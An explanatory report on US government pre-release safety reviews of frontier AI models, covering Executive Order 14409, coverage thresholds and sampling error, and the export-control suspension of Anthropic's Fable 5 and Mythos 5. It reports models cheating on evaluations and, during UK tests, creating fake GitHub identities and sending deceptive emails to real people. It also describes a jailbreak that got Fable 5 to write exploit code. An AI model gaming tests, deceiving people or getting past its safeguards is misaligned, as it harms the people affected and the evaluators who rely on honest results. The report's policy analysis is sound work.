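# Inconsistent government safety reviews of AI models and the demand for published criteria

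## How governments came to review AI models before release

A pre-release review of an AI model is government testing that takes place before the developer makes the model widely available. Governments reserve it for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States the testing falls mainly to a small centre inside the Commerce Department, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had a third name, CAISSI. (It is CAISI below, whatever the year.)

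These reviews began as research collaborations with two companies. They became commercially important in 2026, when the president signed an executive order on early access to models, officials made informal requests, and the government issued one compulsory directive under export-control law. Developers complained that they could not tell which models were subject to review, what finding would stop a release, who made the decision, or how long a restriction would last. These complaints are easier to understand given that the reviews were originally meant to produce information.

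### What a review involves

The developer first gives government evaluators access to the model, sometimes while still developing it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), access at various stages of development.

Evaluators often receive a different version of a model from the one customers will get. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests, such as one for working attack code. If the model only refused, evaluators would learn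 very little about what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

Evaluators test what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. For capability testing, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as CAISI's priorities. One kind of cybersecurity test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system, exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must work its way through a simulated network one machine at a time. To test safeguards, evaluators look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The AI Security Institute's specialists in attacking machine-learning systems do this with the developers,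 partly so that government understands the risks and partly so that the developers can fix the weaknesses.

Developers mostly get back a list of problems. Anthropic published its account of the work in September 2025, and OpenAI published its own in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). NIST cited both as evidence that its evaluations had led to concrete security improvements. Sometimes findings are also made public. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the findings for each domain, with a longer technical report available.

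NIST does not claim the power to hold back a model in either of its announcements of testing agreements, and the 2026 announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements". As far as the published descriptions show, a developer that disliked the findings could release its model without NIST's approval.

### From two agreements to five

The institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. On August 29, 2024, it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed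 out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and harshly criticized the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's instructions to the institute were milder than his criticism. The department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, told it to set up voluntary agreements with developers, and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The institute had already been doing much of this work.

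On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier developer was now taking part. The one substantive change was that the 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick had referred to unclassified evaluations in his statement. Experts from other agencies may also take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

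NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by that date, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST did not break the total down, so CAISI may have done fewer than 40 pre-release reviews. The total is still a respectable amount of experience for an office that, Tom's Hardware noted, had no permanent basis in statute.

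In the United Kingdom, UK AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. The European Union's powers instead rest on the AI Act, a binding law with public classification criteria. The law firm Cooley draws this contrast in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview

The May agreements came four weeks after an announcement that had alarmed many people in Washington. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to release it to the public. Instead, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to a limited group of organisations that it alone had chosen. These included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain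 critical software. Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. Early access was meant to let defenders patch first. Organisations with this kind of access are now called trusted partners.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a check from outside the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

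The testers acknowledged that the range had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. They therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it a foothold. They could not say whether it could attack well-defended systems.

Sceptics also questioned how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* sets out their case, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch brought no catastrophe. UK AISI's next round of tests offers them some support, since GPT-5.5 also completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. But a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in the same round, and solved a second range that the earlier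 version had failed to solve. AISI remarked that a jump in capability does not always need a new model release.

Both observations matter more to the design of a review than the question of hype. If two companies reach roughly the same level within weeks of each other, a government cannot deal with the problem by talking to only one of them. Someone also has to decide whether an earlier test is still valid if a model's success rate can double under the same name.

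The administration's first response was confused. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, describes 48 hours in early May when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, proposed releasing models to the public only after someone had proven them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, backed away from the idea the same evening. Bailey thinks the drug comparison was poor because drug regulators deal with stable, well-understood products. In his view, the real problem was that the government had no dependable way to anticipate new capabilities, and he preferred better information-sharing and a stronger CAISI.

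### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day, saying that parts of the text might get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which was surprisingly mild. It already made the review voluntary and included the disclaimer about licensing that appears in the final version. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had reportedly warned him that companies were cooperating without an order and that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory.

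Trump signed the revised text on June 2, 2026, as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The main change was to cut the government's time with a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which notes that the revision also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult.

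Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks and the prosecution of cybercrime. Section 3 is the part about models. In it Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models and fixing the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination that belongs to the director of the NSA. The other was a voluntary framework. Under section 3(b), a developer that takes part may

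1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The 30 days in the second item run up to the release to trusted partners, and the general launch may come much later. If a developer hands over a model on September 1 and gives its partners access on October 1, the order does not specify whether the public gets the model on October 2 or the following spring. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the text.

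Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit is clear, but it applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already hold under other laws, and the government later used its export control authority in the case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose 30-day period ran to 50 days would need another legal basis for a complaint.

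The order contains nothing on what happens to a company that stays out. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) interprets this omission as room for agencies to create their own incentives, and advises developers to watch for voluntary standards that later become conditions in government contracts. Any answer would likely be in the document that agencies completed in August 2026 to carry out the order, called the federal framework from here on. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

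### Four questions

Whether a review is voluntary or compulsory, the government running it has to decide which models to review, which findings count against a model, who makes the decision and on what terms, and how much of this to publish. An agency can answer one of these questions well and leave the others unanswered, so it helps to treat them separately instead of grouping them under "standards" or "clarity", as people often do.

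Coverage criteria are the rules that say which models the government reviews. Decision criteria are the rules that say which findings justify delaying, restricting or withdrawing a model. A periodic car inspection has both. The rule that every car more than three years old must be inspected is a coverage criterion, and the rule that a car fails if its tyres have less than 1.6 millimetres of tread is a decision criterion. An owner who knows only the first rule knows that she must book an inspection, but not whether her car will pass. The other two questions also apply to car inspections. One is whether the mechanic's decision is final and how soon the owner can get a retest, and the other is whether she can read the inspection manual beforehand.

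Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified criterion for which models are covered, but it contains no decision criteria. The benchmarking establishes whether a model is covered, and section 3 attaches no consequence to anything the government finds during its 30 days. This is coherent for a scheme meant only to inform the government, since an agency that cannot stop a release needs no rule about when to stop one. The difficulty begins when an official who has seen the results asks the developer to wait, because the review then becomes ad hoc, with its criteria, procedure or even decision-maker settled case by case.

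Before the order existed, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed together with the reviewed companies would lack independence. Developers, by contrast, complained that they faced consequences without rules. A government could meet Hatheway's demand for consequences while making the developers' position worse, for instance by blocking more models without disclosing its grounds. Published decision criteria would partly address both complaints, but not her concern about independence.

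Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but the order names nobody to rule on a release. Its 30-day limit applies to the government's access, not to how long a restriction can last. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order lets the agencies decide what is appropriate.

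## Deciding which models are covered

In Executive Order 14409, the two sentences of section 3(a) govern which models are covered. They establish a test of cyber capability, a threshold on that test, and a decision by one official. A developer can learn from them roughly what kind of model worries the government, but very little about whether its own model is covered.

### Section 3(a) step by step

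The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first have to build what the White House text calls a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. This one measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, even though CAISI tests for chemical weapons too. The agencies must also "maintain" the process, and presumably they will make it harder or broader over time, so a model that falls short in the autumn could qualify in the spring without having changed.

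Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that the benchmark is classified because an adversary who understood it could work out which exploits the government can detect. This is a good reason to hide the tasks but a weaker reason to hide the threshold. The order applies the word "classified" to the process, which leaves some doubt about whether the threshold is also secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes both as classified.

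The order also doesn't specify how much detail agencies will include in the assessments they share with developers. An assessment could be a full report, a score, or only a yes or no. A developer might therefore learn that its model scored 61 but not that the threshold was 60, and so not know how close the model was to the threshold.

The second sentence of section 3(a) gives the determination to the Director of the NSA. This could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a particular model is covered, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official then writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

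Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War. The list omits the Treasury, which helps to lead the work of building the benchmark, and the Commerce Department, which is consulted on that work through NIST. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed say in the decision, despite its testing experience.

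Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained in a post that Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reproduces: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His reading of the text is right, because Section 3(a) does not limit the benchmarking to models that developers submit, and the NSA can test any model on sale. The agency still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so a company that stays out of the program can probably delay the label until launch. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to all models already on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, but he did not confirm that any developer had handed over an unreleased one.

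The label also has a use outside section 3. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The label might even bring some developers customers.

### What a developer can predict

Developers can predict the outcome in easy cases. A company should expect a designation if its new model completes simulated attacks that no other model has completed, but it need not worry about a model that writes passable marketing copy and struggles with code. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to start measuring their own models' cyber capabilities and to arrange security clearances for the staff who would work with government evaluators. Hickok suspects that developers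 without these clearances may not learn their own models' results.

Developers cannot predict how close cases will be decided. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. It added that the criteria will not go through notice and comment, the procedure in which an American agency publishes a draft rule and takes objections before adopting it. Nobody outside the government gets a chance to point out a broken task or an oddly placed threshold.

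Section 3(b) offers a partial remedy by letting a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Axios reported that companies wanted this kind of early answer. But when officials went through the federal framework with them at the White House on August 4, they encouraged the companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, but they come later. A developer that submits a model a week before its scheduled launch could discover that it faces a 30-day review.

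The framework, which the White House declined to publish, seems to narrow the range of models covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Only "closed-source" has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to itself. The sources found no clear definition of the other two terms. "State-of-the-art" is an awkward criterion because it depends on what other developers have built, so a model could stop being covered when a competitor launches a better one. "National security risks" could easily extend beyond the cyber capabilities that the order mentions. Semafor's *View* relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers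 and exempt cheaper ones.

Even the clear criterion began to change almost immediately. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on August 5 that officials had told companies at the previous day's meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. By August 12, WIRED was reporting a plan to include such models once they reached frontier level, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. Meanwhile, companies that publish their weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that some of them worried exclusion would hurt them, since customers might prefer a closed model that looked government-approved.

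### Coverage by training compute

The European Union's AI Act has a predictable criterion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. American lawmakers have favoured a threshold ten times higher. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the previous federal threshold, California's SB 1047 and a bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act all use 10²⁶.

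Engineers can estimate training compute on the back of an envelope. For an ordinary language model it is about six times the number of parameters (the weights again) times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens this gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The company knows from unclassified information, before it starts training, that this model will be just above the European threshold and far below the American one. Both thresholds therefore easily meet De Mooy's test that a developer should be able to predict coverage before a training run ends.

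Compute is much worse at predicting danger. De Mooy calls it a screen and not a definition of risk. Developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold. More efficient algorithms get the same capability from less compute, and fine-tuning after the main training run can change what a model does at very little cost. The NSA's benchmark measures something close to what the government is worried about, but developers can't tell whether their models will be covered. De Mooy would combine the two, using a public screen to tell developers that they face a review and then running secret tests.

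This would be an improvement, but the screen only determines which models get tested. When coverage depends on a model's performance, it also depends on how that performance is measured, so publishing the threshold helps less than critics of the order tend to assume.

### Sampling error

Suppose the NSA published a simple rule that covers any model able to complete a certain simulated attack in at least 5 of 10 runs. (The rule is invented.) Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will complete the attack on one run and get stuck on the next. Take a model whose true success rate, the one that thousands of runs would reveal, is 40%. It ought to escape. The probability that it nevertheless gets 5 or more successes is

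P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among 10 runs. The sum is about 0.37. The rule is completely public, and the developer still has a better than one in three chance of an unpleasant surprise. With 100 runs and a bar of 50 successes, the chance falls to about 3%.

| True success rate | Chance of coverage, 5 of 10 runs | Chance of coverage, 50 of 100 runs |
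|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The test can also miss models that should be covered. A model with a true rate of 60% escapes coverage in about one in six ten-run tests. If a model's true rate is exactly at the threshold, its chance of being covered stays close to 50% however many runs are done.

Ten is a realistic number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute gave each of two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints ten attempts at "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network. The first checkpoint succeeded 3 times and the second 6 times, so the invented rule would have exempted the first and covered the second.

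Nobody could tell from these figures alone whether the model got twice as good. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. Even if the two checkpoints were equally capable, with a true rate near 45%, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of three or more successes.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI describes the April version of Mythos Preview, which went to the partners in Project Glasswing, as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. It says people disagreed publicly over whether Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 partly because they had tested different versions under the same name.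 A coverage rule that refers only to "Claude Mythos Preview" would risk the same confusion.

Small samples are common in AI safety testing. The Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four chatbots in spring 2026, but it acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

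Running a model a hundred times on the same corporate network gives a precise estimate of how well it attacks that network, but not of how well it attacks others. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint could finish "The Last Ones" but not "Cooling Tower", so whether it was covered would have depended on which of the two the government had picked.

### Scoring

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

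A tester can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and there are reasonable arguments for each. METR's highest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours, is about 24 times its lowest. The highest figure is probably less reliable than the lowest, since 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks and few test tasks are close to that long. But a rule that covered every model with a horizon above 40 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the counting methods and exempt it under the third. The dispute would be about how to count cheating runs, and more runs would not settle it because the three methods would still treat them differently.

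Cheating is especially hard to define in cyber tests. If a model in a capture-the-flag exercise breaks into the scoring system instead of the target and copies the flag from there, it has not done the exercise, but it has broken into a computer, which is the skill the benchmark is meant to detect. An agency that recorded this as a failure would be discarding some of its best evidence.

In July, during cyber evaluations by the UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Nolan adds that the institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours and did not regard them as separate incidents. A rule based on the number of incidents would therefore need to define what counts as a single incident.

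### Elicitation

The institute had deliberately given those models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The same models would have produced different results with the classifiers on and no internet access. These choices are part of what testers call elicitation, meaning everything they do to draw out a model's best performance. It includes choosing which tools to give the model, how much text to let it generate, and whether to leave its safeguards on.

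The token budget matters more for newer models. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows that on "The Last Ones", GPT-4o's progress levels off early, while that of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climbs steeply past a million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at a million tokens would miss much of this difference. This makes any fixed threshold awkward, because a model can cross it when somebody spends more money.

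It also undermines the advice that developers test their own models first. If the NSA's specialists build better tools for the model than the developer's staff did, or let it run ten times as long, the developer's prediction will be wrong even if its tests were honest.

Switching the safeguards off is probably right for a coverage test, because coverage only determines whether the government takes a closer look, and safeguards can fail or change after release. The government should give credit for excellent safeguards later, when it decides what to do with the model, though a developer might find this unfair.

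### What a usable rule has to specify

For example, an agency could announce that it will test the exact version of a model that the developer plans to give its first outside users. It would run that version 100 times on the third edition of a named cyber range, with the safeguards off, no internet connection, a listed set of tools and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. A run would count as a success if the model takes over the simulated network, even if it does so by breaking out of the test environment. The model would be covered if 60 or more runs succeed, and not covered if 39 or fewer do. If 40 to 59 succeed, the agency would do another 100 runs, and the model would be covered if at least 100 of the 200 succeed.

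These numbers are invented, and an agency might prefer others. The important point is that a developer could run the test in advance. Under this rule, a model with a true success rate of 40% would have less than a 0.5% chance of being covered, and a model with a true rate of 60% would have less than a 0.5% chance of not being covered. A model at 50% would still have a roughly even chance of coverage, but its developer could anticipate this and plan for a review. This precision would require at least ten times as many runs as the ten-run test. The agency could save money by using many short tasks instead of one long attack, but it would learn less about whether the model can sustain a long attack.

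The criteria need to specify the edition of the test as well as the version of the model. The order requires agencies to maintain the benchmark, so they will revise it, and a developer halfway through training needs to know which edition will apply. The simplest solution is to use the edition in force on the day of submission and announce changes some months ahead.

The rule also has to state who may ask for another test and how the results combine, which is easy to forget. Under the ten-run rule, a model with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of being covered. If the agency may test it three times and one result over the bar is enough, that chance rises to 75%. If all three results must be over the bar, it falls to 5%. The invented rule combines results by pooling both batches.

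It also has to state which changes to a model require a new test. Developers update their models too often for an agency to fully evaluate every update, but the Mythos Preview results show that an update can matter as much as a launch. An agency could require a retest after any further training aimed at cyber tasks, or whenever the score the developer reports on a public test rises by more than an agreed amount. The second trigger relies on developers to report their scores honestly, as a voluntary programme already does.

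## What finding justifies stopping a model: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Executive Order 14409 sets no decision criteria. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model whose safeguards government testers had tried to break before launch. Officials did not publish the standard they applied, so it can only be inferred from their actions.

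### From launch to relaunch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, outside firms and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden capabilities. (A narrow jailbreak works for only a few requests.) However, Anthropic acknowledged at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial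 test.

By June 12, US officials had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern that day, a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg (2026), which reported from a copy, said the letter required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any "foreign person" until further notice. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

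The law firm Spencer Fane puts the time allowed for this at roughly 90 minutes (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). It took longer in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening, got replies until just before 9:59 p.m.

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex named more than 100 American companies and agencies that no longer needed a licence, and the exemption extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. (OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.)

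On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. It was still working with the government on access for the wider group of Mythos 5 partners, although the licence requirement no longer applied.

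### How a letter can require an export licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually does this by publishing a rule, but its regulations also let it write privately to one company to say that a particular kind of export now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

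Outsiders at first had to guess which power Lutnick had used, because the letter was confidential. The text emerged on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that he cited:

1. 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" or with a "military-intelligence end user".

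The second provision concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's stated worry fits it well enough, since he wrote that military intelligence users in such countries might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But his order required a licence for every foreign person in the world, so an accountant in Toronto lost access on the same terms as an officer in Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of diversion has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad requirement.

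The order covered foreigners inside the United States through a doctrine called the deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does. A chip maker can comply by checking the papers of a few dozen staff, whereas Anthropic would have had to check everyone with an account within a few hours.

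It is much less certain that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown adds that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

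Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies by comparing access to a model with object code, the version of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

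*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory might cover dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them, which was the point the two sides disagreed on. The department had its strongest legal case for controlling the weights, which are plainly technology. But a control on the weights applies only to Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might need some of them to fix the problem.

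### Reasons, hearing and court review

The Commerce Department had to give very little explanation. It cited its two provisions and the risk of diversion. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Harvard Law Review notes that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

No other agency had to agree, either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need their formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Oddly, four departments might have reviewed an application from Anthropic to let one Canadian customer use Fable 5, but the Commerce Department could impose the worldwide licence requirement on its own.

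Four House members from both parties had questioned this in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, as they read section 4817, must come before controls on an emerging technology. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials had given the company the facts and a chance to respond, and who would decide when access could resume. The department's best answer to the question about process is presumably the phrase "interim controls" in the statute.

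A company in Anthropic's position gets no hearing beforehand and has limited grounds for suing afterward. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside decisions by most federal agencies as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from that review. A challenger can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. After the withdrawal a week later, the government could reply that there was nothing left for a court to block.

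Ordinary judicial review is one of the main things that make an American agency write down its standard and show that the facts meet it. Here the formal remedy was to apply for a licence through a BIS website. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the requirement would otherwise last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. In the end, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

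### What the two sides said about the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The press named Amazon within days, and Anthropic confirmed this on June 30. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain commercially from getting the model suspended. This makes its concern more credible but doesn't show how serious the problem was.

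The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, also relays the claim that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos.

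Anthropic disputed almost all of this on the evening of June 12. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

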